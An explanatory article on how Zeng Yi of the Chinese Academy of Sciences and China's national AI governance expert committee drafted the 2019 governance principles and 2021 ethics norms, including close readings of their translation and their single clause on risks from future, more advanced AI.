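# Chinese Academy of Sciences ethicists and the drafting of China's national AI ethics norms, 2019 to 2026

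## Who writes AI ethics rules in China, and what force they have

Two documents set out China's national AI ethics norms: eight governance principles from June 2019 (the 2019 principles) and a longer set of ethical norms from September 2021 (the 2021 norms). Both came from the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (the governance committee), a small group of scholars and company executives which sat under the Ministry of Science and Technology. Neither document sets penalties for violations. It is unclear how far worries about future AI much more capable than today's influenced the wording of either document, and whether the committee's ethicists played any part in that.

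The most important ethicist here is Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a national research organisation under the State Council (China's cabinet). Zeng works on brain-inspired neural networks and led the writing of "harmonious AI" principles that draw on the idea of harmony in Chinese philosophy. His institute also studies AI ethics. The Berlin think tank MERICS, in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, mentions a project there on how humans and AI relate and on the difficulty of settling liability.

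### From the cabinet to a committee

The governance committee's mandate dates to July 2017, when the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan), a strategy for making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council made a new office in the science ministry responsible for advancing the plan. The office opened in November 2017 with 15 government departments taking part. In 2019 it set up the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, according to the official notice that accompanied the Chinese text of the committee's 2019 principles (*新一代人工智能治理原则*).

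The science ministry is one of several bodies involved in AI policy, and its influence has risen and fallen, as Singer and Sheehan (2025) trace in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*. The ministry led from 2017 to early 2020. From 2020 to late 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, dominated, and the science ministry became "important but clearly secondary". After ChatGPT appeared, the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, gained influence relative to the regulator. The governance committee therefore wrote the 2019 principles while its home ministry led AI policy, and the 2021 norms after that ministry had lost the lead. This makes the 2021 norms an uncertain preview of Chinese regulation, since a different agency was then writing the binding rules.

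### Law, ministry rules, standards and soft law

China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) is an English version of the law that governs how China makes law. Laws rank directly below the constitution. The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes them, and the president signs them. Administrative regulations rank next, and the State Council makes them and the premier signs them. Ministries and certain other central agencies may then make departmental rules. A ministerial meeting decides on each rule, and the head of the ministry signs the order issuing it.

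Departmental rules are binding but limited in scope. They must implement a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order, and without that basis a ministry may not reduce the rights of citizens or organisations or add to their duties. When a matter falls under two or more departments, they must either ask the State Council for a regulation or issue a joint rule. This is one reason Chinese AI measures tend to have many signatories. Seven agencies signed the 2023 measures on generative AI, for instance, and Singer and Sheehan treat the order of the signatures as a rough guide to which agencies have influence.

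The Legislation Law's list of rule-makers does not include expert committees set up by a ministry's office. The governance committee's publications could therefore serve only as guidance, unless a higher body wrote the same content into a rule.

Technical standards fall outside this ranking. Most are voluntary, and the state makes them mandatory only in particular circumstances. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the practice guides from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, as practical guidance rather than binding regulation. Still, a company that wants a regulator's approval has good reason to follow a voluntary standard that explains how to get it. After the 2023 measures on generative AI came out, for example, TC260 worked out the technical details, which gave developers a clearer way to comply.

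By the government's own description, the 2021 norms are soft law, meaning official guidance with no penalty for those who don't follow it. In its announcement of the norms, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), the Ministry of Science and Technology described their purpose as offering "ethical guidance" (伦理指引) to people and organisations that work with AI. Morrison Foerster lists the 2021 norms, the 2019 principles and the 2017 plan as non-mandatory.

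In the cover notice to its *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the State Council instructed provincial governments and ministries to implement the plan conscientiously. The plan is therefore an order to officials, but a company that ignores it breaks no rule.

It is easy to overestimate the effect of voluntary norms like these. MERICS found a large gap in China between broad ethical principles and the standards, laws and company practices needed to implement them. It also found that real concern for AI ethics coexists with the state's use of AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. Still, later binding rules can adopt the terms of a voluntary text, so its exact wording matters.

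### Ethics and risk in the 2017 plan

Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), in *Full Translation*, put the plan into English within two weeks of its release. Most of it concerns research, industry and talent. Ethics comes in first as a set of deadlines:

- by 2020, initial ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas;
- by 2025, an initial system of AI laws and regulations, ethical norms and policies, together with the ability to assess and control AI security;
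- by 2030, a more complete system of laws, regulations, ethical norms and policies.

Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2020) write in *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* that the plan's main aims include making China the driving force in defining ethical norms and standards for AI, leading the world in AI by 2030, and building a trillion-yuan AI industry.

In a later chapter of the plan, the State Council called for research on civil and criminal liability, privacy and property, and for an ethical framework for cooperation between humans and machines. It also asked for a code of conduct. The English translation is muddled here, but in Chinese the code is clearly for people who research and design AI products. The 2021 norms seem to have been written in response to this part of the plan, and the science ministry presented them as a way of carrying the plan out.

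Whether China met the 2025 deadline depends on how loosely one reads the word "initial." By then the internet regulator had binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. But Singer and Sheehan report that the government put off its plans for a general AI law and kept adjusting its existing rules. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this the "small-incision" approach, in which each technology or risk gets a targeted rule.

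China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the change took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). A new Article 20 commits the state, among other things, to "improve ethical norms for artificial intelligence", as translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. This commitment puts no duty on any company, but it may still help a ministry, which needs a basis in a higher text before it can impose duties of its own.

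Officials kept promising more AI legislation through 2026. In March the legislature's leadership planned only "further research" on it, according to Cao and Jiang's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026). By May a vice minister of justice had named comprehensive AI legislation as a priority, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). The State Council promised to accelerate such legislation in the preface to its work plan for the year, but none of the 14 draft laws the plan schedules for the legislature is about AI, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). At the session that closed on 6 November, the Standing Committee ratified an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization and adopted laws on corruption, public-interest litigation and the Antarctic,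 but no AI law, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

On risk, the 2017 plan is mostly about society as it was. The dangers it names are changes in employment, strain on law and social ethics, invasion of privacy and trouble for the norms of international relations. One sentence does separate the near term from the long term, and a reader hunting for early worry about advanced AI will stop at it. But the near-term concern is jobs, and the long-term concern is "the impact on social ethics". (MERICS, summarising the leadership's view, puts unemployment among the long-term challenges. The plan has it the other way round.)

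The Chinese text presents general AI, meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks, as something to build. The State Council calls for mathematical models of general AI (通用人工智能) in a box on basic theory, and elsewhere for hybrid systems, combining people and machines, whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed human intelligence. Neither passage includes a warning. The characters for "superintelligence" (超级智能) appear only by coincidence, in a phrase about large-scale computing facilities. The usual Chinese term for loss of control (失控) does not appear.

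In its AI plan, the State Council wanted China to help study "major international common problems such as robot alienation and safety supervision". Nobody seems sure what "robot alienation" (机器人异化) means. In *China's plan to lead in AI*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, a commenter who retranslated part of the plan explained that the last two characters literally suggest turning into something different, and that Chinese writers typically use them for Marx's theory of alienation. The commenter guessed that the phrase meant robots developing alien values. Another participant passed on a friend's guess that it meant people alienated because robots had taken their jobs. The first reading would make this an early official mention of what English speakers call misaligned AI, but the phrase is undefined and a search for it turned up little besides the plan itself, which is too little evidence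 to support that reading.

### Xi Jinping's "potential risks"

On 31 October 2018 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI. The state news agency's account, translated by DigiChina (*Translation*, 2018), is largely about growth, core technology and China's place in global competition. Towards the end, Xi Jinping called for work on "the analysis and prevention of potential risks in the development of AI", to protect the people's interests and national security and keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable". He also asked for research on legal, ethical and social issues, and for laws, institutions and ethical principles for AI.

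In the published account, Xi did not specify the risks. His remark still carried weight because such sessions serve partly to send signals to lower officials, according to DigiChina's editors, who cite the scholar Yiyi Lu. The governance committee was formed about five months later, so its members had a recent instruction from Xi to think about "potential risks" and were free to decide what those were. The Politburo did not hold another such session on AI until April 2025, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

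### One word for safety and security

English speakers in the field distinguish AI safety (preventing harm from accidents or bad design) from AI security (protecting against attackers, or protecting the state). Chinese uses *anquan* (安全) for both, so translators have to choose. The LessWrong commenter complained that the 2017 translation used "security" throughout the passage on supervising AI, and retranslated it with "safety" in most places. For example, the commenter changed "secure and controllable", the phrase used by Creemers and colleagues, to "safe and controllable". Creemers and colleagues were inconsistent, since in the opening chapter they wrote of AI developing in a "safe, reliable, and controllable" way.

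*Anquan* can be translated as "safety" or "security", and the choice can change what a document seems to be about. To a reader in San Francisco or London, an "AI safety supervision system" suggests tests for dangerous abilities in advanced models, while an "AI security supervision system" suggests censorship and hackers. Singer and Sheehan judge that "AI safety" in China mostly meant content control before late 2022, and that a growing number of senior experts close to the government called for attention to catastrophic risks, such as loss of human control, only after that. The word *anquan* in a text from 2017, 2019 or 2021 is therefore not enough by itself to show concern about advanced AI.

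### A scale for reading the documents

Because so much depends on single phrases, the scale below grades them in four steps, each more explicit about future AI than the one before. The sample sentences are invented.

- (a) Present harms only. "Developers should prevent discrimination in hiring software and leaks of personal data."
- (b) Unspecified potential risks. "All parties should watch for risks that AI may bring and deal with them early."
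- (c) Risks of more advanced future AI. "Research institutes should study the dangers of later systems more capable than those now in use."
- (d) Named general AI, superintelligence, loss of control or extinction. "Laboratories that build general AI must make sure that humans do not lose control of it."

A term counts only where the text presents it as a danger, so a call to build general AI does not count. The word "controllable" does not qualify for step (d), because Chinese officials apply it to AI almost by habit, alongside *anquan*, and it can describe a recommendation algorithm as well as a superintelligence.

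By this measure, most of the 2017 plan's discussion of risk is at step (a). The plan reaches step (b) where the State Council warns in general terms of the *anquan* risks that AI may bring. "Robot alienation" might belong higher, but the phrase is too obscure to grade. Xi's 2018 remark is clearly at step (b).

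## How the governance committee was formed and how Zeng Yi came to sit on it

The science ministry already had a panel of AI advisers when it set up the governance committee. In November 2017, at the meeting that launched work on the 2017 plan, it announced a 27-member Strategic Advisory Committee, which did not include Zeng Yi. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later compiled the members' backgrounds. Seventeen were academicians, the title held by elected members of China's national academies of sciences and engineering, and five came from companies. One of the company members, Min Wanli, told a newspaper that the panel's job was to give the government strategic guidance on AI, particularly on developing the industry. Another member, Gao Wen of Peking University, lectured the Politburo at its 2018 study session on AI, according to *Ethical A.I. in China*, a set of slides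 by Yang, a doctoral student at the University of Illinois.

That panel was mainly meant to help China build AI, while the governance committee, which followed in early 2019, was supposed to consider how to govern it. The committee was about a quarter of the panel's size. Its chair, Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University, was the only person who sat on both.

### February or March 2019

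Sources differ by about a month on when the ministry created the committee. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives February. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2019) reports that the science minister, Wang Zhigang, said March, and DigiChina reports that Xue said the same.

The ministry office that set up the governance committee most likely announced it at its annual conference in February, and people who date the committee to March are probably counting from its first meeting. In Yang's timeline, Xue became head of the committee on 15 February and the first meeting took place on 26 March. CSET notes that the older advisory panel also met on 15 February, at the office's annual conference.

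In early March, Robin Li, the chief executive of the search company Baidu, submitted a proposal on AI ethics to the political advisory body that meets alongside the legislature each spring. *Tech suggestions and proposals from the 2019 two sessions* (Zhang, 2019) reports that Li wanted the government to organise experts from several disciplines to work on the subject. The committee could have been a response to Li's proposal if it was founded in late March, but not if Xue had been in post since 15 February.

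Li, one of China's best-known AI executives, was asking for official work on AI ethics, but he also said that people need not worry about AI surpassing and dominating humans, because the technology "hasn't reached this step and never will". *Expanded intl cooperation on AI research coming* (Zhang, 2019) reports that the minister's remarks that week were about international cooperation and the new social and ethical challenges of AI.

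### What the ministry asked for

According to DigiChina, Xue described the committee's mandate as researching policy recommendations for AI governance and finding areas for international cooperation. Lin, writing for the news site KrASIA in *China mulls regulations on Artificial Intelligence governance*, described it slightly differently, as overseeing research on governance, legal issues and the ethics of the industry. Under either description, the committee was an advisory body. Neither description mentions or rules out future AI more capable than today's.

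When the 2019 principles came out, Xue said he was worried about data privacy, machine ethics, "AI safety and risks", and the misuse of AI for things like deepfake videos, according to a news report by Eudora Wang (2019). Privacy and deepfakes are present harms, so they belong at step (a) on the scale for reading these documents. "AI safety and risks" could cover almost anything and belongs at step (b).

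The committee was writing principles within weeks of its first meeting. On 16 May 2019, at the World Intelligence Congress, an AI conference in Tianjin, the minister said the committee was drafting a governance code that would come out soon, Xinhua reported. He urged the audience to keep a "rational attitude and cautiously positive view" of AI, and mentioned social ethics and social governance as possible difficulties.

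Lin, relying on the Shanghai news site The Paper, reported the same speech differently, writing that the ministry itself was working on the code and would soon publish it for public consultation. Both versions may be right, since the committee belonged to the ministry and an official, Li Meng, attended the first meeting. But if ministry staff did some of the writing, phrases in the finished text are harder to trace to any one committee member. The finished principles appeared on 17 June, so any public consultation lasted at most a month.

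### The seven members

DigiChina published the list of members with their institutions:

- Xue Lan (chair), Tsinghua University
- Li Renhan, Shanghai University
- Huang Tiejun, Peking University
- Gao Qiqi, East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Zhou Bowen, JD.com, an e-commerce company
- Yin Qi, Megvii, a facial-recognition company

Yang places Li Renhan at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, but DigiChina and Liu, who quoted Li at the launch of the principles, both give Shanghai University. The committee itself is easy to confuse with another from the same period. In 2018, the robotics professor Chen Xiaoping was appointed to set up an AI ethics committee and write guidelines for the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, according to Xinhua's *China addresses building ethical AI* (2019).

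The mix of five scholars and two executives suggests that the ministry wanted people who understood technology and policy, and wanted industry's agreement as well. Xue had spent 18 years in senior posts at Tsinghua's school of public policy, and Gao Qiqi ran an institute of political science. Zeng and Huang were on the technical side. Nobody on the list came from the internet regulator, the courts or a consumer group. A committee like this is well placed to write something that AI developers will accept, but less well placed to speak for the people whose faces and data the developers use.

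Zeng held one of the seven seats. He was the only member from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the only one whose earlier work on AI principles is well documented. That probably gave him more influence in the drafting than a single vote would, but the chair was more senior in policy circles, and the ministry had its own views.

### Should companies have had seats?

News reports could make the committee look more academic than it was. Eudora Wang described it as a board of experts from universities and research institutions, which leaves out Zhou and Yin.

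The objection to including companies is that they had a conflict of interest. Megvii's business was facial recognition, one of the technologies that an AI ethics text most needs to address, so an executive of the company was helping to write guidance on its own products. MERICS adds that the government is often a major customer of Chinese AI companies as well as their supporter, and that the companies' ethical pledges often clash with their sales of facial recognition and ethnic-minority analytics to the public security services. On this view, giving a company a seat doesn't balance the state's interests with independent ones, because the state is often the company's customer.

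Megvii had its own ethics committee, which was unusual among Chinese AI companies. The committee was supposed to make recommendations to the board after internal investigations, and there was a procedure for whistleblowers. However, one of the foreign members the company listed told MERICS he had never joined, and MERICS could not establish that the committee had changed anything.

There is a decent case for involving companies. They build and deploy these systems, so they see where the systems fail, and they have reason to deal with problems before regulators or the public turn on them. A think tank under the industry ministry even identified companies as the main bodies for governing AI in the near term. Voluntary principles also depend on companies choosing to follow them, and a company may be more willing to follow principles it helped write.

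Xue later suggested that this had worked. In June 2020 he said that more AI companies had released internal policies based on the 2019 principles (Dou, 2020, *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*). But he was judging the work of a committee he chaired, and in the same interview he complained that companies were still collecting too much user data and protecting it too little.

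These arguments are better reasons for consulting companies than for giving them two of the seven seats. The committee did consult people without making them members. According to DigiChina, the investor Kai-Fu Lee sent written recommendations to the first meeting, and Yang lists him among those who attended. The accounts of that meeting list who came but not what they argued for, so we can't tell from them whether the two executives softened the principles.

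### Changes in membership, and Zeng's colleagues

The committee seems to have been stable, but there is little evidence for this. In June 2020, Dou still listed Xue as director and Gao Qiqi as a member. A year later, MERICS still counted seven members, including the executives from JD.com and Megvii. The only later sources are biographical. SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), a speaker's page on a Singapore government site, lists Zeng as a member of the committee as of April 2025. The newsletter Pekingnology, introducing a translated speech in *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), described Xue as chair of the national expert committee. People leave old titles in their biographies for years, so these descriptions are weak evidence of whether the committee still meets or who else is on it. No revised list of members was found.

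The role of Zeng's colleagues at the Institute of Automation is less clear. Zeng directs a centre for AI ethics and governance there, and its *Team* page lists seven research fellows from the institute, including Enmeng Lu and Cunqing Huangfu. None of the seven has a listed role on the governance committee. Yang includes the 2019 principles and the 2021 norms among the documents to which the centre contributed, but doesn't say who at the centre did what. It would be normal for a professor's staff to help with drafts, comparisons and translations, and the centre's contribution may have been no more than that. Zeng is therefore the only ethicist from the academy with a documented place in the committee's work.

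### What Zeng brought

From 2018, before his appointment to the committee, Zeng was an invited expert at the ministry's research centre on the development of new-generation AI, according to the list of his posts on BrainCog, the website of his brain-inspired AI project. The ministry's reasons for choosing him are not public, but this post is the most likely route onto the committee.

According to the same list, Zeng sat on the international advisory board of a University of Cambridge project called "Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks" from 2018 to 2021. So when the governance committee first met, at least one of its members already had a connection to academic research on the dangers of general AI. The entry doesn't describe his duties, and advisory board members may do a great deal of work or almost none. His role makes it plausible that he would raise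 the subject in the committee, but it doesn't show that he did.

Zeng had also written his harmonious AI principles in 2018, which, as MERICS summarises them, call for a positive symbiosis between humans and machines. Senior officials wanted this kind of work. At the Tianjin conference in May 2019, Wan Gang, a former science minister, said that Chinese study of AI ethics was at an early stage but that the country should explore a way of designing AI based on Chinese culture, according to Xinhua.

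It is less clear what "harmony" requires anyone to do. When Zeng spoke to CGTN at the launch of the 2019 principles, he contrasted it with the "human-centric" approach of many companies and said that China wanted to promote "harmony between the human and ecology", as Liu quoted him. Symbiosis makes more sense as a goal for machines that act with some independence than for a program that scores loan applications, so the idea may have been partly about future AI. But "harmonious society" had been a Communist Party slogan since the 2000s, so a reader can't infer much about superintelligence from the word. MERICS is more suspicious of the phrase "human-machine harmony" in official texts. It thinks the phrase, taken together with the 2017 plan's call for guiding public opinion, may hint at preparing people for more monitoring by AI.

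Zeng's other project was a comparison of what everyone else had written. By 2019 companies, governments and universities had published a great many lists of AI principles, and Zeng started Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles to collect and compare them. Zeng and colleagues gathered more than 20 well-known proposals and analysed their texts by topic, to find out which subjects kept coming up. Five groups did:

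- security and privacy;
- safety and reliability;
- transparency;
- accountability;
- fairness.

General AI and superintelligence are not part of the common core, though some organisations did write about general AI. OpenAI's charter of April 2018, which TechNode notes came out in Chinese as well as English, is almost entirely about it. "Safety and reliability" in this comparison means that a system performs as it should, which matters as much for a driverless car as for anything more advanced.

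Topic counts help in judging the texts that Zeng worked on. A new set of principles compiled from the usual topics would cover privacy, fairness and the rest, but not general AI. If such a text includes a clause on general AI, somebody probably added it deliberately. The counts are crude, since a single sentence can matter more than a page of boilerplate, but they are good enough for that inference.

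### The Beijing AI Principles

Such a clause appeared in the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), for which Zeng was the lead drafter. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute backed by the science ministry and the Beijing city government, issued the principles in May 2019. The published text gives the release date as 25 May, while DigiChina and TechNode give 28 May. Tsinghua, Peking University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, including Zeng's own, endorsed the principles. According to TechNode, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent also endorsed them.

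The document has 15 principles: seven on research and development, three on use and five on governance. Most cover the topics that Zeng had found everywhere in his comparison. Some of his own vocabulary also appears in a principle on cooperation, which refers to a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis" and calls for countries and companies to avoid a "malicious AI race".

The last principle, "Long-term Planning", encourages continuous research on the "potential risks of Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence". It also calls for "strategic designs" to ensure that AI "will always be beneficial to society and nature in the future".

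This is step (d) on the scale, which nothing in the 2017 plan clearly reached. TechNode found most of the newer document bland, but said its acknowledgement of these risks was one reason it had more substance than the principles the OECD had published a few days earlier.

Still, the clause encourages research but includes no steps for laboratories to take before they build more capable systems. It doesn't specify the risks or mention loss of human control or extinction. "Augmented intelligence" is an odd term to list with the other two, since it usually means tools that help people think, many of which already existed.

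The endorsements don't show much agreement with the clause either. Baidu's chief executive said that AI would never surpass and dominate humans, and less than three months later the company backed a document that recommends studying the risks of superintelligence. Baidu may have changed its mind, but more likely nobody there thought that signing a list of 15 principles meant agreeing with the fifteenth.

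The document's official standing was also modest, since the State Council neither wrote nor endorsed it. TechNode guessed that the science ministry had "very likely" approved its publication because the ministry backed the institute. On 31 May, while the governance committee was finishing its own principles, an industry alliance published a third text, a draft pledge on self-discipline.

On 16 May, more than a week before the Beijing AI Principles came out, the minister said that the national committee was already drafting, so Zeng was presumably working on both texts at once. Wording could have passed between them in either direction, and a sentence that they share might have started in the committee's draft.

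## The 2019 governance principles and their sentence on future AI

The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee released its eight principles on 17 June 2019, less than three months after its first meeting. The Chinese text is about two pages long. According to the release notice, the committee made the principles its main job for the year and worked in three stages: a call for suggestions online, repeated discussion among experts, and requests for comment from various parties. *New principles in place for future AI growth* (Zhang, 2019) also mentions "rounds of consultation and public suggestions". Neither the suggestions nor any earlier draft seems to be public, so anyone tracing the origin of a phrase has to work from the final wording.

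Two English versions came out the same day. DigiChina produced one, and China Daily published the other under the name of the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, as *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Zeng Yi's employer, the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019), reposted the China Daily version, which was clearly adapted for foreign readers. For example, where the Chinese preamble has economic, social and ecological sustainability, the English has the "UN sustainable development goals". DigiChina's version is closer to the Chinese, but it also has errors in places that matter here.

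### The eight principles and their audience

In the preamble, the committee addressed all parties involved in AI development. In condensed form, the principles are:

1. Harmony and friendliness. Serve the common well-being of humanity, conform to human values and ethics, and promote harmony between people and machines. Safeguard social security and respect people's rights and interests. Avoid misuse, and never abuse AI or use it maliciously.
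2. Fairness and justice. Protect the interests of everyone with a stake, promote equal opportunity, and remove bias and discrimination at every stage from collecting data to using the product.
3. Inclusion and sharing. Save resources, help every industry modernise, narrow the gaps between regions, teach the public about AI, help disadvantaged groups adapt, and avoid monopolies over data and platforms.
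4. Respect for privacy. Set limits on collecting, storing, processing and using personal information. Let people know and choose, and improve the ways they can withdraw permission.
5. Safety and controllability. Make AI systems more transparent, explainable, reliable, controllable and robust. Gradually reach the point where people can audit, supervise, trace and trust them, and build the capacity to assess and control AI safety.
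6. Shared responsibility. Obey the law and ethical standards, set up ways of holding people accountable, tell people about possible risks and effects, and guard against illegal uses.
7. Open collaboration. Work across disciplines and borders towards an international framework for governing AI, with full respect for each country's own principles and practice.
8. Agile governance. Promote innovation while finding and dealing with risks promptly, keep improving management, and apply these principles over the whole life of a product. Keep studying the potential risks of more advanced AI in the future.

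The committee named the people whose conduct it had in mind only under the principle of shared responsibility: those who research and develop AI, those who use it, and other parties with a stake. Under open collaboration, it listed organisations that should work together, from government departments to companies and the general public. Elsewhere the grammatical subject is usually "AI" or "AI development", or there is no subject at all, which is common in Chinese official prose. A company that reads that bias should disappear from data, algorithms and products can't tell whether the company itself, its supplier or a regulator should remove it. Such vagueness makes agreement easier, and two of the seven committee members worked for companies that might have had to do this work.

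Almost all of this is at step (a) on the scale, present harms. The omission of jobs is curious, because the State Council had treated changes in employment as a near-term danger in 2017, and the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, published a few weeks before the national text, have a separate entry urging caution about AI applications with a huge effect on employment. The closest the committee came to the subject was helping disadvantaged groups adapt.

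The China Daily version also makes some of the committee's demands weaker or stronger than they are in Chinese. The committee wanted to eliminate bias and discrimination, but the English adds "as much as possible". On privacy, the committee "opposed" (反对) the theft and leaking of personal information, but the English has "strictly prohibited", which sounds like a legal ban that an expert committee had no power to impose.

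Outsiders have often overstated the committee's power too. On the day the principles came out, Liu called the committee "the AI branch of the Chinese government". The document database AGORA describes the *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as "aspirational" but also lists them as enacted by the central government, as though the cabinet had passed them. In 2021 MERICS more carefully called them the most official formulation of China's approach to AI ethics up to that point. That was fair, since the competing texts came from a research institute and an industry alliance.

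### Human rights and social security

Both English versions make respect for "human rights" a precondition of AI development. MERICS warned European readers against taking this as support for liberal democratic values. It interpreted "societal security", in the same sentence, as maintaining stability by putting collective well-being, as the Communist Party defines it, ahead of individual freedom. MERICS based this on the party's general outlook rather than on anything the drafters had said. The party regards national security and stability as the highest collective goods and itself as the only legitimate representative of the collective, and from that point of view an ethics code doesn't conflict with the mass surveillance of Uighurs.

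The Chinese wording supports a stronger argument about rights than the one MERICS made. The standard Chinese term for human rights is 人权, but the committee wrote 人类权益, which means something like the rights and interests of humankind. Both translators rendered it as "human rights". The Chinese government used the phrase again in an October 2023 foreign-policy statement on AI, and the official English version, the Chinese Consulate General in Sydney's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), translates it as "the rights and interests of humanity". So the committee hadn't used the liberal term in Chinese, let alone given it a new meaning.

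The committee recognised individual as well as collective rights. The word 人类 can mean humankind as a whole, but in the principle on shared responsibility the committee used it for a right to know about an AI application's risks, which humankind could hardly exercise as a body. There it seems to mean people as opposed to machines. In the principle on privacy, the committee wrote that the individual (个人) has a right to know and a right to choose, and it made no exception for the state. But nobody has to honour these rights. MERICS notes that China's data protection rules, which do have some force, restrict what companies can collect but leave the government almost free to gather and use people's data for policing.

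"Societal security" (社会安全) is more open to interpretation. It contains *anquan*, which means both safety and security, so the phrase could mean only that AI shouldn't endanger the public. China Daily translates it as "social security", which many English speakers will take to mean pensions. MERICS is probably right about how a Chinese official would apply the phrase, given its evidence on surveillance, but it had no evidence of what the seven members meant by it.

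Other readers have stressed how much the Chinese principles resemble Western ones. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarizing research on Chinese AI policy, reports the finding that they "bear some similarity" to those of richer Western countries on transparency, privacy, accountability and human welfare. MERICS itself found that the 2019 principles broadly resemble the European Union's ethics guidelines, including on fairness, the environment and technical robustness, though it cautioned that similar terms may not have the same meaning. China's internet regulator drafted rules on generative AI in 2023, and the Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that countries differed over the details but had little real disagreement over the high-level principles in the draft.

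The 2019 principles have so few details that a European official and a Chinese police chief could both endorse nearly every line, so the text can't settle this debate.

### What the last sentence means

The last principle ends with the sentence on future AI. The first half, 对未来更高级人工智能的潜在风险持续开展研究和预判, means roughly "keep researching and anticipating the potential risks of future, more advanced AI." The second half, 确保人工智能始终朝着有利于人类的方向发展, means "make sure that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity."

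DigiChina translated the object of the research as "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". This moves "future" from the AI to the risks. An English reader could easily imagine the systems of 2019 getting steadily better and causing trouble later. In the Chinese, the subject of study is future systems more advanced than the present ones. China Daily's "higher level of AI in the future" is clumsy, but it preserves this meaning.

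China Daily's translation was less accurate about how the two halves are linked. In its version, research and foresight "are required to ensure" that AI stays beneficial, which makes research the means to a good outcome. The Chinese text lists two parallel tasks, studying the risks and making sure that AI benefits humanity. Taken literally, the second task is enormous, and no amount of research would complete it. Neither half has a subject, and the committee didn't say who should do the research, who should pay for it, or what to do if the findings were alarming.

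The versions also differ on who should benefit. DigiChina has "society" and China Daily has "human society". The Chinese text that Sun Yat-sen University keeps, together with the release notice, has 人类, "humanity". DigiChina may have used a different copy at the time, or translated a little loosely. The 2023 initiative gives some support for "humanity", since the foreign ministry's Chinese text has almost the same phrase, in which AI always develops in a direction that benefits the progress of human civilisation (人类文明进步).

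The difference between "beneficial to society" and "beneficial to humanity" matters a little. The first is a reasonable goal for hospital software, while the second fits better with a danger to the whole species. But the committee used 人类 ("humanity") throughout the document, when referring to humanity's well-being, values and civilisation, so its use in the last sentence is only weak evidence that the committee had such a danger in mind.

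The clause is at step (c) of the four-step scale, risks of more advanced future AI, which neither the 2017 plan nor Xi Jinping's 2018 remarks had clearly reached. "Potential risks" alone would only be step (b), and the committee had already covered unspecified risks earlier in the same principle, where it called for finding and resolving risks promptly. It then added a separate sentence about later systems and used different verbs. People can find and resolve the problems of existing AI, but they can only study and anticipate those of AI that doesn't exist yet. This suggests that somebody on the committee thought of the risks of existing and future AI as different problems.

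The clause falls short of step (d) because the committee named neither general AI nor superintelligence and didn't mention losing control. The State Council had already used an official term for general AI in its 2017 plan, which described general AI as something to build. The fifth principle does include controllability, alongside reliability and transparency, but as a quality of AI systems generally.

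The phrase "future, more advanced AI" more naturally refers to something beyond the next product release, because the committee would otherwise have had no reason to separate it from the ordinary risks in the same paragraph. But the sentence sets no threshold for "more advanced", so an agency could satisfy the clause by studying next year's facial recognition, which is more advanced than this year's.

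Hardly anyone seems to have noticed the sentence. Zhang's and Liu's release-day reports don't mention it, and neither do DigiChina's introduction to its own translation, AGORA's summary, or MERICS's discussion of the principles two years later. The committee also left it out of the 2021 norms.

### The Beijing version, three weeks earlier

Zeng had recently led the drafting of a similar sentence, the "Long-term Planning" entry in the Beijing AI Principles of late May 2019.

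| | Beijing, May 2019 | National, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Last of 15 principles, with its own heading | Last sentence of the last of eight principles |
| AI concerned | Augmented intelligence, general AI and superintelligence | Future, more advanced AI |
| Research | Continuous research on potential risks "should be encouraged" | Continuous research on potential risks, and anticipation of them |
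| Design | "Strategic designs should be considered" | Nothing |
| Goal | AI always beneficial to society and nature | AI always beneficial to humanity |

The committee kept the core idea of continuing to research the potential risks of more capable AI and ensuring that AI always remains beneficial. The national wording is slightly firmer in one respect, because the committee called for the research directly, whereas the Beijing drafters only asked that it be encouraged. The committee also added anticipation (预判), which implies trying to foresee the dangers.

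The biggest loss is the specific terms. A civil servant who reads "superintelligence" can look it up and find a literature about machines that outthink people and may not obey them, but "more advanced AI" doesn't lead to any particular literature.

The national text's omission of "strategic designs" also matters, though less than it may seem, because the phrase was vague and the Beijing drafters gave no example of such a design. But the phrase did suggest that people should build AI differently because of long-term risk, as well as study the risk. In the national text, only the broad demand to keep AI beneficial still suggests a change in how AI is built.

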